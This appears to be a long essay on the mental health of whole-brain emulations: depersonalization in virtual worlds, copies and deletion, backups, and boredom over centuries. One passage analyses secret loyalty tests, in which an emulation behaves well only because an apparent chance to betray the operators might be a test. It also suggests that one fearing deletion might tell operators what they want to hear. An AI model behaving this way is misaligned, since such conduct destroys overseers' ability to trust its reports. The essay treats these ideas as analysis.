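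Mild episodes of depersonalization are common. *Neurovisceral phenotypes in the expression of psychiatric symptoms* reports that 74% of people have one at some point in their lives, while 1–2% have the chronic disorder. Young people seem more prone to depersonalization. *Impact of depersonalization on the course of depression* cites one survey that found clinically significant symptoms in 11.9% of students aged about 16, and another that found them in 0.8% of adults with an average age of 55.

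Stress, panic attacks and some drugs can trigger an episode of depersonalization, according to *Real virtuality* (Madary and Metzinger, 2016). *Co-occurrence of dissociation and anxiety and depressive disorders in adults* describes a study in which 49 of 61 patients with panic disorder (80%) experienced depersonalization during panic attacks, although the figure in other studies ranges from 7.8% to 82.6%. An episode usually passes, but depersonalization disorder often lasts for years. *Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation in the treatment of depersonalization* reports that medication has mostly failed to help much.

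The usual measure of depersonalization is the Cambridge Depersonalization Scale, a 29-item questionnaire in which people rate how often they have each experience and how long it lasts. The maximum score is 290, and clinicians often treat 70 as the threshold for the disorder. One item asks whether people have to touch themselves to make sure they have a body. A newly started emulation might do this for sensible reasons, so its operators should look for a score that stays high or rises after the first few weeks.

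Showing an emulation pictures and asking whether they look real would probably not detect derealization. *Lifting the veil* suggests that people with derealization can still judge individual images normally, even though their experience as a whole seems unreal.

### Damped emotion

The leading explanation of depersonalization is still the one Mauricio Sierra and German Berrios proposed in 1998. In their account, part of the frontal cortex suppresses emotional responses under severe threat while the person stays alert. This may help someone act calmly in a car crash. If the suppression continues afterwards, the person still sees their kitchen and their children clearly, but both seem unreal because seeing them no longer brings the usual feelings.

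Patients' symptoms fit this account. *Emotional Experience and Awareness of Self* says that patients with the disorder almost always have emotional numbness. Their bodies also react less than usual to unpleasant things, although they report a lot of anxiety. *Neurovisceral phenotypes* describes an old experiment in which Lader and Wing recorded two panicking patients' skin conductance, which varies with sweating. Both patients became depersonalized during the recording, and the normal fluctuations in conductance stopped.

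Two patients is a very small sample, and the timing doesn't show which change came first. A person may find nothing frightening because nothing seems real. But if Sierra and Berrios are right, an emulation could develop the disorder in two ways. It might panic when it first wakes in a virtual body, and its brain might respond as a living brain would. Or a modelling error might weaken its emotional responses without any threat. It would then feel unreal from the start, and rest would not help.

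A missing heartbeat probably would not cause the disorder by itself, since people with spinal injuries or autonomic failure mostly keep their emotions. An error in how the emulated brain produces emotion is a more serious risk, because even a perfect virtual body would not correct it.

### Delusions of a staged world

Some people believe their world is fake. In *The "Truman Show" delusion* (2012), the psychiatrist Joel Gold and his brother Ian, a philosopher, described patients who were convinced that someone was filming their lives and broadcasting them as entertainment. The name comes from a 1998 film about a man whose home town is the set of a television show. McGill University's *Why some people think they're trapped in a real-life "Truman Show"* (2012) puts the number of patients at five. One travelled to New York to check whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 had really happened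 or were a twist in his show.

Another patient, Mr D., actually worked on a reality television programme. Mind Hacks' *A delusional life on film* (2012) reports that he came to believe he was its secret contestant and that a film crew paid by his family was controlling his thoughts. In the two weeks before he went to hospital, he slept less, talked rapidly and became irritable and paranoid.

These cases are weak evidence of how a healthy person would react to learning that they were an emulation. Mr D. had other signs of illness, and the illness probably caused his belief rather than resulting from it. The patients also held their beliefs against the evidence while everyone around them disagreed, whereas an emulation would have good evidence and friends who confirmed it. The Golds' patients mostly felt persecuted, but someone can live in a simulation without anyone plotting against them.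 The Golds also reported on psychiatric patients, so their cases can't show how many people suspect the same thing and carry on with their lives.

The cases are more useful as a warning about diagnosis. Operators really could watch an emulation and control its surroundings, so a psychiatrist could not treat every claim that this is happening as a symptom.

| What the emulation reports | Possible explanation |
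|---|---|
| The walls are software | An accurate belief |
| The walls feel like stage scenery, although it knows nothing has changed | Derealization |
| The wallpaper contains messages meant only for it | A delusion |
| The operators are secretly testing it | A delusion, a reasonable guess or the truth |

The psychiatrist would need to see the operators' records to judge the last claim. Changes in sleep and speech, like those of Mr D., would be better evidence of illness than the claim.

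### What virtual reality does to people

People in virtual reality know that what they see is artificial, but their bodies often react as if it were real. Madary and Metzinger describe an experiment in which volunteers wearing headsets stood at the edge of a virtual pit. Their heart rates rose and they sweated more, though they were on a ledge less than four centimetres high. *Presence Is Reality* (Singleton and Fotopoulou, 2026) argues that the brain uses the same processes to make virtual and physical places feel real. If so, a well-made virtual world would probably feel ordinary to an emulation most of the time, whatever the emulation knew about the hardware.

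Knowing that an experience is virtual still seems to make some difference. Singleton and Fotopoulou point out that frightening events in virtual reality rarely seem to cause lasting trauma. That may not reassure an emulation, which might be unable to leave its virtual environment.

Virtual reality can also make people feel detached afterwards. In 2010 Frederick Aardema and colleagues gave 30 healthy people questionnaires before and after a session. Depersonalization and derealization increased, and the participants felt less present in the physical world. The increase was larger in people already prone to such feelings.

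Aardema's team had no comparison group, but a later trial by Carina Peckmann and colleagues did. The journalist Dolan (2022) describes it in *Virtual reality can induce mild and transient symptoms of depersonalization and derealization*. The researchers randomly assigned 80 healthy people to play the fantasy game Skyrim with a headset or on an ordinary screen. After half an hour, symptoms tended to rise in both groups, but more with the headset. The symptoms stayed below the level that would concern a doctor, and the effect was no longer evident the next day.

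In *Immersive Virtual Reality Gameplay Alters Embodiment, Time Perception, and States of Consciousness* (De Pisapia, Polo and Signorelli, 2026), 72 students played another game for 35 minutes on a screen, with a headset, or with a headset and a treadmill. Both headset groups scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher than the screen group on "positive depersonalization", a pleasant loosening of the usual sense of self. If scores follow a bell curve, the average headset player scored higher than about 79% of screen players. The difference in derealization could have been due to chance. The students answered the questionnaire only after playing, and 16 of the 93 recruits dropped out with motion sickness, so the effect on people in general is uncertain.

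Symptoms of depersonalization and derealization don't appear to worsen steadily with more use of virtual reality. *Experiences of Depersonalization/Derealization Among Users of Virtual Reality Applications* (Barreda-Ángeles and Hartmann, 2023), a survey of 754 users, found no linear relationship between symptoms and hours of use over six months. Symptoms were more common among people who had longer sessions and among newer users. This could mean that people get used to virtual reality, or that those who feel worst give it up.

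Madary and Metzinger suggested that heavy use of virtual reality might damage the brain's ability to make the physical world feel real, though they called this speculation. They recommend long-term studies and want researchers to exclude volunteers prone to dissociation and warn the others that some effects may last. An emulation project could adopt the screening and the warning, but it could first study long-term effects only by observing an emulation as it lived.

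The after-effects of virtual reality appear when people return to the physical world, so in one respect they are a poor guide to an emulation's life. An emulation that stayed in one virtual world would not make that transition, but one that spent its mornings in a robot and its afternoons in a virtual office would make it every day. It might do better with a similar body in both places.

### Should it matter that a world is simulated?

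The philosopher David Chalmers argues that a simulated world is real. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003) he considers someone who has lived in a simulation all their life. He says that if they discovered this, they should conclude that tables are made of computation, not that tables don't exist. Similarly, people still believe tables exist after learning from physics that they are mostly empty space. Something is a table because of how it behaves and relates to other things, and a simulated table can hold a cup in the simulated world. Most of the person's ordinary beliefs would therefore still be true. In *Reality+* (2022) he adds that people could lead fully meaningful lives in virtual worlds.

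An emulation's position is different, because it remembers the physical world. Chalmers accepts that someone who had recently entered a simulation without knowing it would have many false beliefs about their surroundings, such as that they were at home in Tucson. An emulation that knows it is in a simulation avoids this mistake, but it may still feel a loss, because a virtual copy of its old house, even if it is a real virtual house, is not the one where its children grew up.

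Hanson (2001) argues in *How To Live In A Simulation* that people who might be simulated should, other things being equal, care less about others and live more for today. His example is a simulation of a single party, made to entertain one visitor from the future. The programmers would save computing power by simulating only the people in the building, and would end the program when the party was over. A guest who knew this would have no reason to save for retirement or send money to Ethiopia, because the guest would never retire and nobody in Ethiopia would be simulated.

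Hanson doesn't need the reader to be sure of any of this. He weights each possibility by its probability, so if p is the chance that distant people are only empty scripts,

value of helping them = (1 − p) × value if they are real

If p is 10%, helping them is still worth 90% as much as before, which would change few decisions, but if p is 99%, helping them is worth only 1% as much, which would change most decisions.

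This argument conflicts with Chalmers less than it first seems to. Hanson's partygoer stops caring about Ethiopia because nobody has simulated it, not because simulated Ethiopians would be unreal. Hanson's argument depends on whether other people have minds and whether the world will continue. An emulation could know that the people outside are real and that its work affects them, and then the argument would give it no reason to care less about them. The argument would apply more strongly to the emulation's virtual neighbours if some were simple programs and nobody had told it which.

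In *Re: How To Live In A Simulation*, Hanson (2001) quotes the computer scientist Hal Finney's objection that such advice depends heavily on what the people running the simulation want. An emulation could ask its operators what they want. Hanson also suggests being entertaining, and keeping important people happy and interested, so that the simulators don't lose interest and end the program. An emulated researcher could act on this advice, and one who feared deletion might start telling the operators what they wanted to hear.

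People may not mind living in a simulation. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that their lives so far had been an artificial experience and that they could now leave it. Madary and Metzinger report that many chose to stay. De Brigard thinks people prefer whatever they are used to. If he is right, a new emulation might at first long for the physical world but, some subjective decades later, not want to go back. This change in its values would be harmless unless it also stopped caring about the people in the physical world.

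### Glitches, numbness and dishonest operators

Glitches are the best-supported cause of feelings of unreality in a virtual world. In *Trait dissociation is associated with dissociative experiences arising from disrupted multisensory integration* (2025), Moffatt, Roel Lesur and colleagues had healthy volunteers watch their own arm through a headset while a brush stroked it for a minute. When the picture lagged an extra second behind the touch, the 87 people in the analysis felt less as if the arm was theirs and more as if their surroundings were unreal. In a second task with shorter delays, the sense of owning the arm weakened steadily as the lag grew.

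At a speed factor of 1,000, a fault that delayed the picture by one millisecond of clock time would produce the same one-second lag, and the operators' monitoring software might not record it. People who had more dissociative experiences in daily life reacted more strongly, but this trait explained only about 12% of the variation, so the timing would still need to be fixed even if operators chose candidates with low scores.

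Faint bodily sensations could make glitches harder for an emulation to dismiss. Moffatt and colleagues cite research in which people who dissociate were worse at sensing their own heartbeats, although this doesn't show that weak bodily signals cause dissociation. An emulation with faint bodily sensations and lagging vision would have two reasons to feel detached. If it then panicked, it might feel even more detached. An operator might stop this cycle by explaining the fault at once, if the emulation believed the explanation.

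An emulation might have good reason to doubt that the people around it are real. Madary and Metzinger warn that the makers of a virtual world control the user's whole environment and could make someone think they were talking to a person when only software was replying. They also say that a virtual world feels more real when other people in it recognise and respond to the user. Operators might therefore be tempted to fill an emulation's world with convincing fake friends. This could work well until the emulation found out, but it would then have reason to doubt its real friends too.

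Secret tests would create the same problem. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects that emulations who find themselves in strange situations will suspect a simulated test of loyalty, and will behave loyally in case it is one. Suppose that a share q of apparent chances to betray the operators are tests, that a real betrayal would gain the emulation G, and that failing a test would cost it L. Betrayal pays only if

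(1 − q) × G > q × L

If 99 out of 100 such chances are tests, the gain would have to be more than 99 times the loss.

This gives operators an easy way to discourage betrayal, but it makes good behaviour weaker evidence of loyalty, because a disloyal emulation would behave well for the same reason as a loyal one. The method can also fail when the emulation can't tell what the test is for. If a manager asks it to hide a bad safety result, it may wonder whether the operators are testing its obedience or its honesty. In a real emergency, it might waste time working out what the operators want.

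Frequent testing could also harm an emulation that had no intention of betraying anyone. Any odd event, even a real software fault, could look like a test, and the emulation would have no independent way to check. Operators could reduce the harm by telling it in advance that tests will happen, and by never faking a death, a disaster or a message from its family. It would still have to wonder whether a strange request at work was a test, but it could believe a message saying its sister was ill.

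## Being copied, deleted or restored from a backup

An emulation's operators can save its state, start many copies from the saved state, delete any of them, or restart one after an accident. No human has been through this, and people disagree about whether a deleted copy dies. What a copy believes about this matters for its sanity, because a copy that expects to die will probably behave differently from one that expects only to forget a morning.

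### A thousand copies for an hour

Suppose Nadia, an emulated accountant, agrees at 9 a.m. to check the books of 1,000 companies. The operators start 1,000 copies from one snapshot of her, each in its own virtual office. At 10 a.m. they draw lots, keep one copy and delete the other 999. The remaining copy collects the wages for all 1,000 hours.

At nine o'clock, before the copying, this looks like a good deal to Nadia because she can focus on the certainty that someone with her memories will be alive at five past ten, remembering only an hour's work. But she could also reason that 1,000 people are about to remember signing the agreement and that 999 of them will be deleted, which gives each copy a 0.1% chance of surviving.

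Copy 417 can't ignore it, because she remembers signing a moment ago and was looking forward to dinner with a friend. The dinner will go ahead, but almost certainly without her, and the friend won't notice any difference.

By 9:55, copy 417 has 55 minutes of memories that no other copy shares. Most are about invoices, but she may also have worked out how to make peace with her brother, and the copy that survives may never have the same idea. Deleting her would destroy memories, and perhaps an idea, that Nadia didn't have when she signed.

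This is one reason consent given beforehand may not hold. Another is that the harms and benefits go to different copies. A patient who agrees to a painful operation is also the one who recovers, whereas copy 417 faces deletion so that another copy can collect the wages. Sandberg points out in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that contract law doesn't settle whether an agreement binds both copies when one of the parties is copied.

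People do change their minds in this way. In a small study that Jay Christensen-Szalanski reported in 1984, most of the women wanted to avoid anaesthesia when asked before giving birth. Many of them wanted it during active labour, but a month later they again preferred to avoid it. A 2014 review of patients' wishes about end-of-life treatment was more reassuring. In most of the studies, over 70% of patients kept the same preferences. But if 10% of Nadia's copies changed their minds, 100 people would be asking the operators to stop.

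The copies might not change their minds independently. They all start from one snapshot in nearly identical rooms, so a thought that upsets one could easily occur to hundreds. The operators might see no objections on Monday and hundreds on Tuesday, after Nadia had spent the evening at a funeral. At a speed factor of 1,000, the hour takes 3.6 seconds of clock time, so nobody outside could consider an objection before it ended unless the software paused the copies.

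Asking Nadia afterwards would not reveal the problem, because only the surviving copy could answer. After 100 such mornings, she would remember 100 hours of work and no deletions, although the operators had deleted 99,900 copies. Each new copy would also remember surviving every time, so she could not use her memories to estimate her own chances.

### Do the deleted copies die?

Hanson expects a short-lived copy of an emulation, or "spur", to treat its end as a decision about whether to remember the last few hours, rather than about dying. In *Extropy* he compared the loss to forgetting a party because you were too drunk.

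This is a prediction about which people will be copied, and Hanson bases it on selection. Suppose 100 emulations get an offer like Nadia's and only one accepts. For the next hour, 1,000 of the 1,099 emulations running (91%) are copies of the one who accepted. If attitudes to deletion stay fairly stable, workers who accept being deleted will soon outnumber everyone else.

Selection could produce workers who accept deletion because they believe it isn't death, but that wouldn't make the belief true. It would also favour workers who think deletion is death but are willing to die for their team, as some soldiers are. Both kinds of worker would accept the job, but they might feel very different shortly before being deleted.

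The philosopher Derek Parfit gives a reason to think deletion matters less than it seems. *Thought experiment 12* (Edmonds, 2025) retells his best-known example, in which a machine scans a traveller's brain and body and sends the instructions to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica. In the simple version, the first machine destroys the traveller. In a second version, the traveller survives the scan but will die of heart damage within days, while the replica lives on. Parfit thought that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character. The dying traveller won't be linked in this way to the replica's future, because the two have already begun to diverge, but Parfit still considered the situation about as good as ordinary survival.

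Parfit supported this with the example of a sleeping pill he had taken. People who take it stay awake for an hour but later remember nothing of the second half. If Parfit solved a problem during that half-hour, he would have to write himself a note, as if to another person. Few people would regard the end of that half-hour as a death. Copy 417 could leave a note about her brother in the same way.

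Others hold that each copy is a separate person, who dies when the operators delete her. Suppose copy 417 learns at half past nine that one copy will soon be in severe pain. She will hope it's one of the others, even though they are all equally continuous with the Nadia who signed. If she has a separate interest in avoiding pain, she seems to have a separate interest in living past ten o'clock. Parfit could accept that the copies are different people, so the dispute is over whether a close successor makes up for having no future experiences of one's own.

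Sandberg takes a position in between. He told Live Science that death is usually bad for several connected reasons, including suffering and the irreversible end of experience and identity. An emulation restored from a backup loses only the memories formed since that backup, so it can have "partial deaths that do not seem as bad".

| View | What Nadia can expect before the copying | What copy 417 can expect near the end |
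|---|---|---|
| Hanson: forgetting | An hour's work and a large payment | A dull hour that nobody will remember |
| Parfit: continuity | Everything that matters will continue | Nearly everything that matters will continue in another copy |
| Each copy dies | 999 people will die | She will almost certainly die |
| Sandberg: partial death | Many small losses | The loss of an hour, with most of her life preserved |

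Deletion may not be necessary. Hanson says a spur could instead retire to a much slower speed, and that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed. If Nadia's copies work at a speed factor of 1,000 and retire at human speed, all 999 cost about as much as one working copy. After 250 such mornings, though, the operators would be supporting almost 250,000 retired Nadias, at the cost of about 250 working copies.

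### What philosophers and other people believe

In the PhilPapers survey, the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers in 2009 and 2020 whether someone would survive Parfit's machine. In 2020 they also asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. *Who Are You?* (Carroll, 2009) gives the 2009 figures.

| Question | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
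| Teletransporter, 2009 | 36.1% | 31.1% | 32.6% |
| Teletransporter, 2020 | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Mind uploading, 2020 | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

Opinion on the teletransporter changed less than the table suggests. The 2020 survey covered many more departments, and its figures leave out people who skipped the question. When Bourget and Chalmers compared similar departments, the swing was at most about three percentage points.

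The uploading result doesn't show that most philosophers would regard Nadia's copies as dying. Some may have answered "death" because they doubt that software can be conscious, and only 39% thought that some future AI systems would be conscious. The teletransporter question is closer to the case of copying a running emulation, since the copy is the same kind of thing as the original. But neither question covers two copies that exist at once.

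Weaver and Turri, in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, asked ordinary people whether one person could be in two places at once. The participants consistently judged that this was possible, although many philosophers assume that everyone thinks it is impossible. Someone who shares the participants' view might find it easier to accept being deleted while another copy lives on. But the participants were reading about other people, and none of them expected to be deleted.

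The wording may also affect people's answers. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* discusses two stories by the philosopher Bernard Williams. In one, two people swap memories and characters, and readers tend to think that each person has moved to a new body. In the other, someone tells you that he will erase your memories and then torture you. Most people still dread the torture, although the body would no longer hold their memories. Nadia's consent form could likewise read "you will not remember this hour" or "we will delete you at ten". Both would be accurate for 999 of the copies, so if she calmly agreed to the first wording, that would be poor evidence that she accepted the second.

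### Restoring someone from a backup

In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya, a conscious AI with human emotions, who makes a backup in March and dies in a parachuting accident in August. The restored Shriya wakes up feeling as if she had fallen asleep in March. She has lost five months and has to retake a knitting course. If the last backup had been ten years old, the loss would be much closer to death, and a backup from when she was five would bring it closer still.

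The restored Shriya would also face obligations that she doesn't remember. Schwitzgebel asks whether she should give lectures in China that she promised in July and now dreads. She would have her values from March, but her friends and employers would know her as she was in August. They could mistake the difference for a change in her character when she has only missed five months.

Backups could also make an emulation reckless. Schwitzgebel suggests that Shriya may have been willing to parachute because she had a backup. If she dies because she packed the parachute badly, the restored Shriya hasn't learned from the mistake and may make it again. He also imagines that the restored Shriya becomes severely depressed and kills herself, hoping that an earlier version will find a happier way forward. A human with the same illness has no such reason to think that suicide might help. The restored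 version would have the same vulnerabilities, so avoiding another depression would depend on whether her circumstances changed.

For a fast emulation, a backup made last night could be very old. At a speed factor of 1,000, a crash at a random moment between daily backups would destroy an average of 500 subjective days. To keep the loss below one subjective hour, the operators would need to save a snapshot every 3.6 seconds of clock time. Frequent backups therefore matter more than they would for a robot like Shriya that lives at human speed. (Operators might also restore an old snapshot deliberately to undo a change in values.)

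### Amnesia, twins and people who know they will die

Sedation is probably the nearest human equivalent to losing an hour of memory. Patients who take midazolam before a medical procedure can often talk and follow instructions, but later remember little or nothing of it. In transient global amnesia, people stop forming new memories for several hours. They still know who they are but ask the same questions again and again, and many are anxious. Afterwards they have a permanent gap in their memory, but don't usually feel that someone died.

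These cases support one of Hanson's claims, that people can lose hours of memory and carry on much as before. But they show how survivors feel, and in Nadia's case the concern was never how her surviving copy would feel. Sedated patients also expect to wake up in the same bed, and midazolam itself reduces anxiety. A patient's brain continues from the state it has reached, so moods and some learning can outlast the memories, whereas nothing that happens in a deleted copy affects the surviving copy unless someone passes on a message.

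*Killed by Bad Philosophy*, an essay by the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, describes operations in which surgeons cool the brain to 10°C and stop the blood flow. Neurons stop communicating for up to an hour, yet patients wake up as themselves. This is good evidence that a person can survive a complete pause in brain activity, so it should reassure an emulation that its operators plan to pause and restart. It is weaker evidence about deletion, because the patient has only one brain, which the surgeons restart.

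Identical twins show that being very similar to someone doesn't make either person replaceable. In 1993 Nancy Segal and Thomas Bouchard reported that people grieved more for a dead twin than for most other relatives, and that identical twins grieved more than fraternal ones. Twins don't seem to regard each other's survival as their own. Nadia's copies may identify with each other more than twins do, because they all remember the same childhood and the same signature, while twins have separate memories.

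Hanson argues in *Extropy* that a copy in a very large family would try hard to be different, even in its values. He says that identical twins who grow up together differ more than those who grow up apart. But in 1990 Bouchard and colleagues found that the two groups were about equally similar in personality. A long-lived copy might still want to stand out among a million others, but the twin evidence gives little reason to expect it.

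People who know they will soon die are often calmer than others imagine. In 2017 Amelia Goranson and colleagues compared blog posts by terminally ill patients with posts that healthy people wrote while imagining themselves in the same position. The patients' posts used more positive and less negative language. The team found a similar difference between the last words of death-row prisoners and the last words that other people imagined.

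But the patients had months to adjust, and the prisoners usually had years. Both groups were also speaking in public, and the comparison leaves out those too distressed to write or speak. A copy with an hour to live would get the news suddenly, while in good health and with work to do. We should expect some copies to be calm, but we can't tell from these studies how many.

### Would backups end the fear of death?

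Linssen and Lemmens (2016), in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, argue that uploaded people would still fear death. Backups make death a matter of degree, but no backup is perfectly safe. Anyone with access to the system could erase or secretly copy an emulation, and the emulation might not control the hardware it depends on. These dangers would be less obvious in daily life than illness and ageing are to us, but a war or a computer virus would remind people of them. Linssen and Lemmens also expect people to get used to any level of safety and then demand more.

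The anthropologist Ernest Becker wrote that an accident would be ten times more absurd, and so ten times more threatening, if it took 900 years from someone instead of 90. This seems too simple. A healthy 20-year-old can lose far more years than an 80-year-old, but young people don't live in proportionately greater fear. The better argument for expecting emulations to fear death is that they depend on other people. An emulation whose operators could delete it over a missed payment would have a practical reason to be afraid, however many backups it had.

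Linssen and Lemmens also describe a virtual-reality study in which researchers told participants that a university would store a digital likeness of them for generations. When the participants learned that this wasn't true, they were so angry that the researchers stopped the study. They may have cared about living on in some form, or they may just have been angry at being deceived. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) cites an experiment in which atheists became less afraid of death after reading that medicine might extend life indefinitely. Reliable backups might similarly reassure an emulation.

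Linssen and Lemmens draw partly on terror management theory, which holds that people cope with the knowledge of death by clinging to their culture and its values. If the theory is right, frequent deletions could change an emulation's values, because each reminder of death would make it more attached to its own group and more hostile to the group's critics. In a 1994 experiment, Americans who had written about their own death showed a stronger preference for an essay praising the United States over one criticising it.

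Many Labs 4, a large project led by Richard Klein, repeated that experiment and published its final results in 2022. It analysed data from 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants and could not reproduce the effect, even where the theory's supporters had advised on the method. Some of those supporters objected that the team had departed from its original analysis plan. Another group then reanalysed the results in many ways and still found little support for the effect. People do fear death, but there is now much less reason to expect that reminders of deletion would make emulations tribal.

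### "Lena" and *Permutation City*

Two works of fiction give clear predictions about how copies might react. "Lena" (2021), a short story by the writer qntm, is written as an encyclopedia article about the brain scan of a researcher named Miguel Acevedo, which companies have copied and put to work millions of times. Most scans in the story panic as soon as they start. Acevedo's is popular because it wakes up cheerful and cooperative, but it becomes less willing to work if it learns that the original Acevedo is dead, so the companies lie to it about the date and tell it that he is enjoying his retirement.

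The prediction in qntm's story "Lena" that cooperation depends on ignorance is plausible, but qntm invented the story and its data, so it isn't evidence. According to the discussion page *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), qntm later wrote that "Lena" isn't about uploading at all. The story does illustrate a danger that Hanson takes seriously, which is that thieves could force stolen copies to work in secret. An emulation might reasonably fear this more than deletion.

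In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), copies can end their own existence, and many do so within minutes. The rate depends on what the person has left behind: 15% of copies made from very old or dying people choose to end, compared with all copies of young, healthy people whose bodies are still alive. These numbers are fictional, but the hypothesis is precise enough to test. If Egan is right, a copy with a healthy original would be more likely to end its own existence than one whose original had died, whereas Parfit's view suggests that a living original should comfort the copy.

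### Choosing people who don't mind deletion

A company that wanted short-lived copies would look for people who accept deletion, which could affect the values of every emulation it runs. Hanson wrote in *Extropy* that investors would seek capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values". Pliable values would be an odd choice for a project that depends on an emulation's values staying the same. If an investor can easily persuade someone to accept deletion, the next operator may be able to persuade them of something else just as easily.

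Candidates might accept deletion for different reasons. One might agree with Parfit, another might be devoted to the project, and another might think their own life matters little. Yet another might care little about any copy's life, including those of other people's copies. All of them would sign the form, so a company that looked only at willingness could not tell them apart.

Choosing people for their philosophical beliefs alone might do little harm. David Yaden gave 314 professional philosophers the PhilPapers questions and personality measures, and found little or no sign that personality or demographics predicted their views. But philosophers are trained to separate arguments from feelings, and answering a survey is much easier than agreeing to be deleted.

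Studies of the public have found more links between personality and attitudes to uploading. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, 1,007 people read about a scientist who uploads his mind as his body dies, and rated how moral his decision was. People who felt that their lives mattered in the wider world tended to approve less (correlation −0.19). The paper cites earlier work in which people who scored high on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for personal gain, approved more.

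A weak correlation can still matter if the company is very selective. Suppose that accepting deletion has the same correlation of −0.19 with feeling that one's life matters, and that the company takes the 1% of candidates who accept deletion most readily. If scores follow a bell curve, these people are on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in acceptance, so

expected difference in mattering = −0.19 × 2.67 ≈ −0.5 standard deviations

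About 69% of candidates would feel more strongly that their lives matter than the average person chosen would. This is only an illustration, because the study measured approval of uploading and deliberately avoided any case with two copies.

The people who volunteer to be uploaded may also be poorly suited to this work. *What Makes People Approve or Condemn Mind Upload Technology?* (Laakasuo et al., 2018) reports studies with a total of 952 participants, in which people who were more anxious about death were more accepting of uploading. If fear of death leads people to volunteer, many of them will hate the idea of being deleted, and a screening questionnaire could again favour those who hide their feelings best.

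The greatest effect may be on how emulations treat each other. If people who regard deletion as forgetting become the majority, they will probably write the rules and manage the staff. A manager who has had thousands of her own copies deleted might sincerely see no harm in deleting a colleague who begs her not to. Before scanning candidates, a project should therefore ask them both whether they would accept deletion themselves and whether they would let a copy live if it no longer agreed to be deleted.

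## A life of several hundred years

Elina Makropulos, the heroine of Karel Čapek's play, is 342 years old and doesn't want to live any longer. Her father, a court physician, gave her an elixir that stopped her from ageing. Since then she has lived under a series of names, and she has become bored, cold and indifferent. She says that singing and silence are the same in the end. She refuses another dose and dies. Emulations are software, so they would not age unless someone programmed them to.

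### Williams's dilemma

In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams used Elina's story to argue that nobody should want to live for ever. He distinguished two kinds of desire. A conditional desire matters only if you are going to be alive anyway. You may want a dentist to fill your tooth, but you don't go on living in order to have it filled. A categorical desire, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up, gives you a reason to stay alive. Williams thought Elina had run out of categorical desires.

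He argued that this would happen to anyone whose character stayed the same. Character limits what can interest a person, so only a limited number of experiences can matter to them. Someone who lives long enough will have had all of these experiences, and can then only repeat them or do things they don't care about.

Williams thought a longer life is worth wanting only if the person living it is still you and the life connects with the aims that make you want to survive now. A change of character could relieve boredom by bringing new interests, but it might not meet these conditions. If Elina had become a contented beekeeper with none of her old concerns, the beekeeper might have enjoyed life, but the young singer would have had little reason to want that future.

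An emulation with a fixed character might lose all motivation, and one whose character changes might drift away from the values that made people trust it. Both would be bad for a project that relies on the emulation. Williams gave no estimate of how long either would take, so his argument can't establish whether they would happen within 300 years.

### Would everyone get bored?

The American philosopher John Martin Fischer replies that some pleasures don't run out. People enjoy good food, music and sex again and again if they leave enough time in between. In The Philosophers' Magazine he compares varying one's activities to a farmer's rotation of crops, a comparison he borrows from Kierkegaard. Someone could study physics, walk by a stream, have dinner with a friend and go back to physics refreshed.

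Some evidence suggests that spacing out a pleasure keeps people from tiring of it. In 2011 Leonard Epstein and colleagues served 32 women macaroni and cheese five times. Those who ate it daily soon lost interest and ate less, but those who ate it weekly did not. But five weeks is very short compared with 300 years, and people can keep enjoying a dish without it giving them a reason to live.

Gorman, in *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, argues that boredom depends on whether anything seems worth doing, so a person can be bored even when plenty of pleasant things are available. Fischer's fallback position is that even if all his projects ran out, he would still choose life over death, much as a bored passenger on a long flight does the crossword and doesn't wish for the plane to explode. He may well be right about himself, but an emulation in that state would be no use to anyone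 who needed it to finish a piece of research.

Fischer also cites Thomas Nagel, who said that if someone offered him another week of healthy life every week, he would always accept. Fischer says this amounts to choosing to live for ever. The two choices aren't quite the same, because you can accept one more week knowing only how you feel now, but to choose to live for ever you have to predict how you will feel every week from now on.

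In *Immortality without boredom*, Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009) distinguish situational boredom, which has a particular cause, such as a dull lecture, and ends with it, from habitual boredom, a lasting lack of interest in things generally. Elina's boredom is habitual. They argue that a realistic account of what makes people bored gives no reason to think everyone would end up like her.

If interests ran out with time, older people should be more bored than younger ones, but they seem to be less bored. In 2017 Alycia Chin and colleagues published a study in which nearly 4,000 American adults repeatedly reported how they felt over about ten days, and boredom was more common among the young. This is only weak evidence against Williams, because the study compared people of different ages instead of following the same people as they aged, and even the oldest had lived for less than a third of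 Elina's 342 years.

Whether someone would run out of interests over several hundred years probably depends a great deal on temperament. Gorman compares the activities that could interest a person to a personal library, which may be much smaller than the library of everything there is to do. Someone can go to the opera many times to please a grandmother and never come to like it. Gorman thinks a few people might have an endless supply of interests, such as a painter who always wants to beat her own best painting, but that nobody has good grounds for believing they are one of them. A project choosing whom to emulate would also lack good grounds for identifying such people, since no candidate has lived for more than about a century.

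### Forgetting as a cure

Greene (2017) argues in *Value in Very Long Lives* that repetition bores people only if they remember it. A meal at a favourite restaurant feels fresh if you have forgotten the last one. If memories fade gradually, as ours do, even an endless life might never seem repetitive, provided it is varied enough.

Gorman objects that memory is selective, and we may be least likely to forget what interested us most. Research on language learning partly supports this. In 1984 Harry Bahrick reported on 733 people who had studied Spanish at school or college. They forgot a lot in the first three to six years, but then hardly any more for the next 25 or so. Those who had learned Spanish best remembered the most. A chess master might therefore have to wait a very long time before the game felt new.

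Forgetting could also make value drift worse. A 342-year-old emulation might remember almost nothing of its 40 years as a human, including why it had agreed to help the people outside. It could read a record of its reasons, but reading that it once loved someone would not necessarily make it love them again.

Greene also suggests treating boredom directly, as doctors already treat depression, since controlling the brain makes it possible to control moods. This would be far easier in an emulation than in a living brain. But removing boredom would carry the same risk as removing mental fatigue: the emulation might spend a second century on an idea that had already failed.

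### How much people change in one lifetime

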